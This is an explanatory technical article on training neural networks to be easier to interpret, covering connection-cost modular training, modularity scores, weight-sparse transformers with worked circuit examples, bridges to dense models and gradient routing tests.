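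Trying every possible arrangement of neurons would take far too long, so BIMT considers only the few neurons in each layer whose incoming and outgoing weights have the largest total size. For each of these, it makes the swap with another neuron in the layer that lowers the connection cost most, if any swap lowers it. In the experiments, it did this every 200 training steps. Liu and colleagues usually trained with a weak penalty, then one ten times stronger, then the weak one again.

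### What the modules looked like

| Task | What the wiring showed | Result without BIMT | Result with BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Two parallel modules, one per formula | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
| Three sums built from the same squares | Three active neurons in one layer, one per square | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| Square root of a sum of squares | One neuron that tracks the quantity under the root | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
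| Addition modulo 59 | Three modules | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Nine active neurons for each input symbol | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Inferring a line's slope from one example (small transformer) | A sparse network, with the slope spread over several neurons | Loss 0.000072 | Loss 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | A sparse network that ignores the blank edges of the image | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

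Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the accuracies, but on the third formula the loss rose about elevenfold while remaining small in absolute terms.

The clearest successes are the formulas, where the researchers knew the right decomposition and could see it in the network's connections. Addition modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours (40 plus 30 gives 11), is harder to interpret. The trained network had three visibly separate modules, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy on the whole task, from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent. The researchers concluded that the modules work together in something like a vote. The modules would fail a test for double dissociation because damage to each one harms the same ability.

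The layout also depends on chance. When the researchers added random noise on the order of one millionth to the starting weights, the modules were mostly in the same places, but the wiring between the later layers was quite different. Different random starts gave more varied arrangements. A developer who retrains a model therefore can't assume that an earlier map of its layout still applies.

All of these networks trained on a laptop processor in two hours or less. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines whether the method helps software that searches for circuits automatically.

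### Recurrent networks and game-playing agents

Two later papers applied the method to tasks other than formulas and digits, though not to large models. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each time step, on 20 cognitive tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. They placed its 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and used the same connection cost as the worked example, a plain L1 penalty plus a distance penalty. After training, about 100 of the neurons did most of the computation.

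Ordinary recurrent networks already contain groups of neurons that are active in the same tasks, but those neurons are scattered. To test whether BIMT brings them together in space, the researchers grouped neurons by how their activity varied across the tasks. They then counted the isolated neurons, meaning those with no neighbor from their own group, and compared the count with 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons. Networks trained with L1 or with no penalty had about as many isolated neurons as the random arrangements, and the BIMT network had clearly fewer. BIMT also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1. When the neurons were arranged along a line instead of a grid, the trade-off was only about as good as L1's, but the spatial grouping remained. The results were similar on a harder set of 84 tasks.

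*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents moved around small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles (in two or three dimensions) or to find the correct key out of two. The networks that chose their actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

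Soligo and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with roughly $\log(d\,|w| + 1)$, where $d$ is the connection's length and $w$ is its weight. L1 penalizes two weights of 0.4 as much as one weight of 0.8, so it doesn't favor having fewer connections of the same total size. At length 1, using natural logarithms, the new penalty is 0.67 for the two weights of 0.4 together and 0.59 for the single weight of 0.8, so it favors the single connection.

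As the penalty grew stronger, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement. Neuron swapping also sorted the inputs and outputs, placing the horizontal coordinates of objects next to the actions "left" and "right". At the strength where modules first appeared, the agents' average success fell by 11.4 percent in the two-dimensional obstacle game, 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional one and only 0.8 percent in the key game. The networks had at most about a tenth of the usual number of parameters, but training took 17 percent longer.

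As the penalty grew stronger in the obstacle games, the networks relied more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles. The connections that carried the obstacles' positions presumably didn't increase reward enough to offset the penalty. The resulting networks were easier to interpret, but they followed a different policy from the one an unpenalized agent would have learned. In a safety setting, the penalty may first remove information that is rarely needed but important.

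### How to tell whether a network is modular

We can often judge modularity by eye in a network with 32 neurons per layer, but for larger networks we need a score and something to compare it with. Filan and colleagues use a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 groups and score the division by its normalized cut, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the connection. Dividing the normalized cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group.

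Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits. After training, the researchers pruned them by setting the smallest weights to zero in stages until 90 percent had been removed. The pruned networks scored 8.88, meaning that on average 74 percent of a group's connection strength still led outside the group, compared with about 86 percent in networks with fresh random weights. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called such networks "still rather monolithic".

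A network can get a low score even if training hasn't organized anything. If a layer has a few very large weights, some grouping will keep most of them inside groups by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and scored each shuffled network. The shuffled versions of the pruned digit networks averaged 9.18, and all five trained networks scored lower than every one of their own shuffles.

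The comparison with shuffled networks matters most for L1. Before pruning, the weights of networks trained with L1 on the digits were arranged less modularly than chance would produce. These networks scored 9.06, which looks better than the 10.02 of networks trained without L1 but is worse than the 6.50 average of their own shuffles. L1 networks did beat their shuffles on a task involving polynomials, so the result doesn't hold for every task. It does show that a developer can make a network much sparser without making it more modular, a problem that BIMT's distance term is meant to address.

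### Penalizing a network that is hard to split

Since the normalized cut depends on which groups one picks, it isn't convenient to minimize directly. Filan and colleagues use a substitute from graph theory. Let $C$ be the table of connection strengths between neurons, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total connection strength. The normalized Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1}C$$

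where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the network consists of $k$ completely separate pieces, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of $L$ are all zero. If a few weak connections join the pieces, the $k$-th eigenvalue is small.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Each input connects to its own output with strength 1 and to the other output with strength $\epsilon$. The second eigenvalue is then

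$$\mu_2 = \frac{2\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

which is 0 if there are no cross-connections, 0.4 if $\epsilon = 0.25$, and 1 if all four connections are equally strong. In this example it equals the normalized cut exactly. In general the eigenvalue only gives a bound, but it changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

In networks of this kind, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones alters the strengths in $C$ without changing the network's function, so training could lower the penalty without making the network more modular. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled each neuron to a standard size. They then penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues while training a smaller network on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

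| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | Score (lower is more modular) | Average score of shuffles | Networks that beat all their shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the clustering penalty lowered the network's score, but it lowered the score of versions with shuffled weights more, so the improvement seems to come from the sizes of the weights and not their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement improved too, but the share of digits the network misclassified rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent. Filan and colleagues call this little loss in accuracy, but it seems large for such an easy task.

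A method that needed less computation worked better. Before training as usual, the researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the rest. On the full-sized digits, the pruned networks scored 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffles, and less than half of a group's connection strength now led outside it. Their accuracy was 98.3 percent, practically the same as without the tags. The method helped much less with convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and after pruning none of them scored better than all of its shuffles.

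### What training and pruning each contribute

Filan and colleagues separated the effect of pruning on modularity from that of learning by training networks on images made of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't learn anything, and their score before pruning was 10.29, no better than at the start of training. Pruning reduced it to 9.34, but shuffled versions of the pruned networks scored 9.33, so the reduction came only from having fewer weights.

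With 3,000 random images and longer training, the networks could memorize the labels. After pruning, they scored 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, and each of the ten networks scored better than all of its shuffles. So pruning alone makes a network sparser, but its connections are more clustered than chance only when the network has learned something. In another test, the researchers kept the pruned pattern of connections and shuffled only the surviving weights. The trained networks still scored better than these shuffles, so the clustering depends on the strengths of the surviving connections as well as their locations.

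What a network learns affects how modular it becomes, but training on two kinds of image did not seem to give each kind its own region. Trained networks beat their shuffled versions by a wider margin on composite images with a different digit in each half, where the network had to add the two digits, than on images whose halves showed the same digit. The addition task requires the network to recognize two digits separately in every image. When the researchers mixed handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines in one dataset, the scores fell between those for digits alone and lines alone. They would have expected a lower score than for either if the network had set aside different regions for the two kinds of image.

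Virology in a language model looks more like the second case, because it is a topic that only some documents cover, not a separate calculation that every document requires. The experiment is small, and Filan and colleagues question how far it generalizes because the line images are so artificial. Still, it gives no reason to expect a topic to get its own module just because people see it as distinct.

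### Penalizing connections between preset clusters

A developer can also choose the groups before training and penalize the connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, did this with what they called an "enmeshment loss". The simplest penalty of this type assigns each neuron $i$ to a cluster $c(i)$ and adds up the weights that cross:

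$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{c(i)\neq c(j)} |w_{ij}|$$

Under this rule, a weight of 0.8 adds nothing to the penalty if it lies within a cluster and 0.8 if it lies between clusters. Unlike BIMT, which penalizes every connection and lets boundaries form during training, a preset penalty fixes the boundaries in advance and penalizes only the connections that cross them. It also avoids the eigenvalue calculation, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

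Golechha and colleagues turned to training because they found pretrained models highly unclusterable. This is compatible with Filan's result that well-known image classifiers are more clusterable than their shuffles. VGG-16, one of those classifiers, was more clusterable than all 100 of its shuffles, but 65 percent of an average cluster's connection strength still led outside the cluster. Studying one cluster at a time requires a much lower percentage.

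Using automated interpretability measures, Golechha and colleagues found that their loss led clusters to learn different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. This follows partly from the design, because when two clusters hardly interact, a circuit inside one can't be larger than that cluster, and circuits in different clusters can't overlap. Smaller circuits are therefore a gain only if accuracy holds up. The more informative finding is that the clusters learned different functions instead of duplicating each other. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) continued the work with its own measure of clusterability. Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, a day after the latest revision of the 2025 one, so the newer paper may have replaced it.

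### Finding out what a module does

The developer knows where a preset cluster is, as with a routed region, but no term in the loss specifies what the cluster should learn. The connection cost and the eigenvalue penalty don't specify this either, since they depend only on the weights. The developer therefore has to work out what each module does after training.

Soligo and colleagues used software to detect modules in the reinforcement-learning agents, combining groups that were well separated in the wiring with groups whose neurons were active together. They then disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50 and observed how the agent's behavior changed. Disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent in one network and up and down moves by 95 percent in another. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less cleanly separated, and disabling the one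 for left and right reduced those moves by only 42 percent.

This worked well partly because the inputs and outputs already had names. A module that connects horizontal coordinates to "left" and "right" is fairly easy to interpret. The recurrent networks were harder, since the researchers could group their neurons by function only because they knew which of the 20 tasks the network was doing at each moment. A language model uses the same embeddings and output vocabulary for every subject, so its inputs and outputs don't reveal which subject a module handles. To find a virology module, a developer would again need labels, such as text already known to be about virology.

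## How to train a weight-sparse transformer and read its circuits

Weight-sparse training fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance, whereas a penalty on connections discourages them but lets training determine how many remain. Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI team that found the quotation-mark circuit, trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then pruned each model to the parts it needed for one small task and tried to explain what remained.

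In a dense network, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, a neuron can freely spread a concept over hundreds of residual channels. Weight sparsity prevents this by leaving each neuron only a few connections, so the researchers expected it to push a model toward keeping each concept in a few places.

### Training with a fixed number of connections

Most of the Python models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. In each training step, the optimizer updates the weights as usual, then the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix, including the embeddings, keeps the same fraction of its weights.

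Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. They are 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the optimizer changes them by −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05. The new values are 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.05. The program keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.8 and 0.4, so the third connection replaces the second. This can happen because the optimizer still computes gradients for absent connections. But the program resets the weights it doesn't keep to zero after every step, so an absent connection has to become larger in magnitude than the smallest kept weight in a single step, and real steps are much smaller than these.

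That may be one reason it helps to start with a dense model. Gao and colleagues steadily reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or over the first 80 percent for their largest and sparsest models. They also raised the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Without this adjustment, reducing the weights gradually did not help.

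A few other choices matter to anyone who wants to repeat the work:

- At each point where the model reads, writes or computes, only the largest quarter of the activations (the values that pass through the network) survive. This mild activation sparsity gave simpler circuits for the same capability, but a stricter limit made the trade-off worse.
- Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to stop it from going permanently silent. This raised the loss somewhat, and the researchers are not sure they would do it again.
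- One dense table predicts the next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it saves the sparse weights from having to memorize common pairs.
- Training became unstable without a limit on the size of the gradient, and at high learning rates it also needed a gradual warm-up.

A penalty that smoothly approximates the number of nonzero weights is more like a connection cost than the simple cutoff is, but it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

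### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

A sparse model still has too many connections to read at once, so the next step is to find the ones that matter for a particular behavior. Gao and colleagues count four things as nodes: an MLP neuron, an attention channel (one entry in the query, key or value that an attention head uses), a layer's read from one residual channel, and a layer's write to one residual channel. Edges are the nonzero weights that join nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (one read, one neuron and one write) and two edges.

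They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In another, it must follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program learns which nodes to keep. Every node $i$ gets a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the program replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

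$$x_i\,H(\tau_i) + \bar{x}_i\,\bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. A node with $\tau_i = 0.3$ works normally. One with $\tau_i = -0.1$ is frozen at its average, so it no longer carries any information about the input. The program then adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimize

$$\ell_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

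where $k$ is the number of nodes still working and $c$ sets the price of a node. Gradient descent can't use $H$ as it stands, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. For the backward pass only, the program therefore borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

Finally, the program searches for the smallest $k$ that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. It also rescales the circuit's final outputs, though the researchers say the justification for this step is unclear. The results depend heavily on settings such as $c$, so they ran 256 rounds of pruning for each pair of model and task. The circuits were much smaller than those they got by ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

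Someone has to choose the subject at this stage, as with modules formed by a connection cost. For virology, the task might be to complete a sentence about influenza with "virus" or "bacterium". The circuit would show how the model makes that choice, and perhaps little else that the model has learned about influenza.

### Smaller circuits, and what they cost in capability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss. But counting edges somewhat favors sparse models, because ten channels feeding ten neurons make 100 edges in a dense matrix and perhaps a dozen in a sparse one.

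An independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models generally had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but on the third only some did, and the difference was smaller. The replication also found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that misrepresents how the full model works.

With the total number of weights held constant, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse prediction of Python. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave both smaller circuits and better prediction. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, so it can represent more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections to explain. Gao and colleagues tried this with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, in models with up to about a billion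 weights in total. Training on more text also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

Even in the good models, the average circuit was not tiny. The chart of these results has an axis marked from 512 to 4,096 edges per circuit. The researchers chose simple-looking circuits to explain by hand, and each took about a day's work, including removing stray nodes that the pruning program left.

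### The string-closing circuit

The simplest circuit closes a string and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, after reading `print("Circuit sparsity`, the model must decide whether to close the string with a double or single quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists the parts involved: five residual channels, two neurons in the first layer, and one query-key channel and one value channel in a single attention head much later in the network.

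The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, whose embedding writes to one channel if the mark is double and another if it is single. The two neurons in the first MLP combine these signals into a quote detector, which is positive for either mark, and a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The attention head then has to get the type from the start of the string to the end. An attention head computes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far:

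$$\text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}$$

Here $q$ is the query at the current position, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value at token $t$. The circuit uses the quote detector as the key, the type classifier as the value, and a positive constant as the query.

Suppose, for illustration, that the query is 4 and the key is 1.5 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then has a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$, and every other token has a weight of 1. With ten other tokens, the opening mark gets about 98 percent of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, respectively. The head writes this number to the fifth residual channel, where a positive value favors a double closing mark and a negative value favors a single one.

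Gao and colleagues also tested parts of the explanation outside the task. When they fixed the query at a constant across all the training text, the loss rose by about a sixth as much as when they removed it, so describing it as a constant loses little. The fifth channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else in the training text. They acknowledge picking this node because it was unusually tidy.

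Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the circuit from the weights alone, without starting from prompts about quotation marks, because its four central parts have only 41 edges attached to them.

### The bracket-counting circuit

The circuit for closing lists also relies on attention, but it uses an average to count opening brackets. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In the third layer, a value channel of one attention head adds these together into a signal that is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it gives all tokens nearly equal weight and averages the signal over the text so far. Two layers later, another head applies a threshold to this average, and the model closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough.

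If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then the average after $n$ tokens with $b$ opening brackets is

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{b}{n}$$

After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list should make the model mistake the flat list for a nested one, because the circuit counts that bracket too.

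Both predictions held in the full, unpruned model. As the researchers lengthened the nested lists, the model became less likely to close them correctly, and its performance fell as the depth signal did. A stray bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because a wrong explanation would probably not have predicted such a specific failure on inputs the researchers hadn't used to develop it.

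The explanation is less complete than the one for strings. To reduce it to a simple diagram, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. They warn that rescaling can conceal superposition if used freely. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the omitted attention channels and neurons have another 1,217.

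A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Where the program creates the variable, one head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward.

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges connecting them to the network | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
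| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | It would probably be difficult |

The last column matters for finding a capability that nobody thought to test for. A researcher who starts at one of the bracket channels has hundreds of edges to follow and needs the bracket task to tell which ones belong together. For an unforeseen capability, there would be no task to prune on. Counting brackets is also much simpler than anything a safety researcher would worry about.

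### Why sparse models are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, even though multiplying by a zero weight takes no work.

Weight-sparse transformers are inefficient partly because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the chip must either multiply blocks made up mostly of zeros or use the slower circuits. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to deliver each weight separately, so the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

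Training also requires extra compute and memory. Because any absent connection may return, the program needs a gradient for every possible weight, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. Sparsity is also introduced gradually, so the model is only partly sparse for much of its training. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but they prioritized quick experiments and did not build most of it.

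They also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still have several functions, and some also carry information in how strongly they are active. For example, the bracket circuit's depth signal has one level outside a list, another inside a flat list and a third inside a nested one, so a label such as "inside a list" would not fully describe it. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appeared at ICML 2026 as Gao's paper did, tests whether people can understand single weights, rather than nodes, across all the training text.

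In a post about the work, Leo Gao wrote that the expense makes it unlikely anyone will train frontier models this way. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and to learn general lessons from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

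### Bridges to dense models

People use dense models in practice, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates the other way.

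Part of the training loss measures how accurate these translations are. The rest tests whether the two models can take over from each other partway through a calculation. If $S_i$ stands for running the sparse model from point $i$ to the end, and $y^d$ is the dense model's own prediction, then one term is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^d,\; S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\bigr)$$

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The dense model runs as far as point $i$, the bridge translates, and the sparse model finishes. A matching term covers the switch from sparse to dense. Training uses only one switch per run, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

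A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with a four-layer dense model whose input ended inside a double-quoted string. They moved the sparse model's quote type channel toward its value for single quotes and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with words such as `while` from other lines. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

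These tests show that directions in the dense model's activity correspond to the sparse model's nodes and affect the dense model's output in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model computes those directions through the same circuit. Bridges also don't reduce the compute needed, because the sparse model still has to be trained. The researchers suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important text, such as examples of deception or refusal, so that it has less to learn.

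### Cheaper methods in 2026

Using less sparsity is one way to save computation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used the same training rule, but in its main comparison with dense models, the sparse models had one nonzero weight in four instead of one in a thousand.

Another approach is to limit how many neurons are active instead of how many connections the model has. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and let only the eight most active fire for each token. It predicted text as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. Their measurements across 35 models suggest that lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight requires MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

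The circuits were also small. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons gave the word "eat" 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave it. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to do the same, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas Gao's must work across a whole task. The counts also include only MLP neurons. The attention heads and the weights between neurons remain dense, so it may still be hard to tell how the 12 neurons that matter interact. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also uses sparse activations, and aims to reduce the resources needed to put very wide layers into a narrow transformer.

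The most direct attempt to get sparse wiring without sparse training is sparse weight decomposition. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary trained model and replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

A new row of units sits between $A$ and $B$. Each unit reads from a few inputs through $A$ and writes to a few outputs through $B$. A unit that reads from ten inputs and writes to ten outputs has only 20 edges but contributes to 100 entries of $W$, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one.

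The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimize the error on activations $h$ from a small sample of text, within a fixed budget of $K$ nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Using real activations lets the method use its budget for inputs that the model encounters. A version that uses only the weights stays closer to $W$ but predicts text less well when the budget is small. Once the matrices are in place, researchers can rank the new units by their effect on a task and ablate them as they would ordinary nodes.

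Yan and colleagues compared this decomposition with sparse training on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. They replaced all 48 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving about a third as many nonzero weights as the original had. Errors built up from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. After they adjusted the remaining weights on a little more text, without adding any connections, the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, about 0.7 percent of the 2.9 billion used for sparse training.

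The circuits were about equally compact on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the decomposition's circuits harmed performance, while ablating those of the model trained from scratch did little or no harm. But Yan and colleagues trained the from-scratch model without Gao's activation sparsity, so sparse training may be able to do better. The token count also leaves out GPT-2's original training, which makes it misleading for a developer who doesn't already have a dense model.

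It isn't clear that the decomposition gives units as readable as those in the string-closing circuit. Gao's sparsest models keep one weight in a thousand, while this comparison kept about one in three. Yan and colleagues examined six prominent units from a circuit for comparing numbers and found that four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, but they caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning. In their largest test, on Qwen3.5-27B, the decomposition again needed much less text than rival methods and gave circuits with fewer edges, but they replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model dense.

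## How to judge which networks are easier to inspect

Gao and colleagues chose the string-closing circuit partly because it is easy to read, so comparing whole networks requires measures that cover many behaviors or many parts. An inspector can count the nodes and edges in each circuit, or check whether a description of a single part still holds on new text. If a developer trained the network with labels, the inspector can also check whether a named concept is located where the developer intended. The hardest test is whether someone who has studied a circuit can predict what the model will do with new inputs.

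Gao and colleagues passed that last test when their account of bracket counting predicted two errors in the full model. Most other studies rely on measures that software can compute. Researchers have mainly tested label-guided networks on the location of a concept and label-free networks on the size and clarity of their circuits, so there is no common scale for comparing the two families.

### Counting nodes and counting edges

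The size of a circuit depends on what we count. Take two layers of five nodes, with every node in the first connected to every node in the second. That makes 25 edges. If only 10 percent of the weights survive, about three edges remain, but there are still ten nodes. For layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ nodes in which a fraction $d$ of the possible weights is nonzero, the expected number of edges is

$$E \approx d\,n_1 n_2$$

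so the edge count falls in proportion to $d$, while the node count doesn't depend on it at all.

Three edges can join at most six of the ten nodes, but the other four may matter through their connections to other layers. If they do, an inspector has to work out what all ten nodes represent, as in the dense network.

The number of edges still matters because an inspector has to follow a node's incoming edges to find out how it gets its value, and following one is easier than following five. The edge count is therefore a rough guide to the work of tracing each step, and the node count to how many things need a meaning. The share of the network's surviving weights that the circuit contains is also useful. In the example, this share is 100 percent both before and after, so the circuit shrank only because the whole network did.

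The sparse and dense Python models differ sixteenfold in their number of edges, but that doesn't by itself measure how many fewer things an inspector would have to understand.

### Checking that a concept is where the developer put it

Cloud and colleagues ran their simplest localization test on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The images were handwritten digits, and the code had 32 numbers. During training, they routed digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16. They also penalized large values in the code to encourage the halves to specialize.

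The main decoder, which sees the whole code, learned to reconstruct all ten digits. Its success doesn't show that the halves are separate, because the bottom half could contain information about the digit 3 that the decoder doesn't use. The researchers therefore trained a second decoder, which they called a certificate, to reconstruct every digit from the bottom half alone. Training it didn't change the code. The certificate learned to draw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture whatever the digit was. The results hardly varied over 20 runs.

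This separation is hard to get because digits share strokes and curves. When the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder on only one group of digits, its encoding was good enough to reconstruct the other group as well.

A certificate is a good model for tests of location because it looks for information where that information should not be. Its result depends on the decoder, which here was a small three-layer network, and a stronger one might recover more. Sixteen numbers together encode the digits 0 to 4, but the test does not show how they do so or what any one of them means.

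The second test used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Wherever the next token was " California" (with its leading space), Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient to every entry of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. Within those layers, the model could then learn to predict that word only through weights that write to the first entry.

To see what the entry had come to represent, they looked at the end of the model, where each token $t$ has a list of numbers $u_t$. Apart from a rescaling step, the model scores the token by multiplying this list with the stream $h$, entry by entry, and adding up the results:

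$$s_t = \sum_j h_j\,u_{t,j}$$

Adding $c$ to the first entry of the final stream therefore changes the score by $c$ times the first number in the token's list. The researchers ranked tokens by the size of that first number relative to the list's Euclidean length. If lists had only two entries, a token with the list (3, 4) would rate $3/5 = 0.6$, and a token whose score depended only on the first entry would rate 1.

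" California" came first, followed by two variants of the same word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". Cloud and colleagues had not routed any of these other tokens, so the entry came to represent related concepts through something like absorption. They could also steer the model toward writing about California by adding a single number to this entry while the model ran. Earlier steering methods generally need a value for every entry in the stream.

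Steering is good evidence that the entry affects the output, but the entry's name is too narrow. An inspector who saw it become active might conclude that the model was processing text about California when the sentence was about Oregon. The ranking also covers only the entry's effect on the output, so an inspector would still have to find out which inputs activate it and through what steps.

Later work on routing has not focused on those steps. *Beyond Data Filtering* studies its mechanism using gradient norms and per-token loss. After ablation, the loss rose across biology tokens generally rather than on a few extreme cases. Roland and colleagues judge their modules by loss and compute ratio. Neither paper lists a circuit inside a routed region among its main findings.

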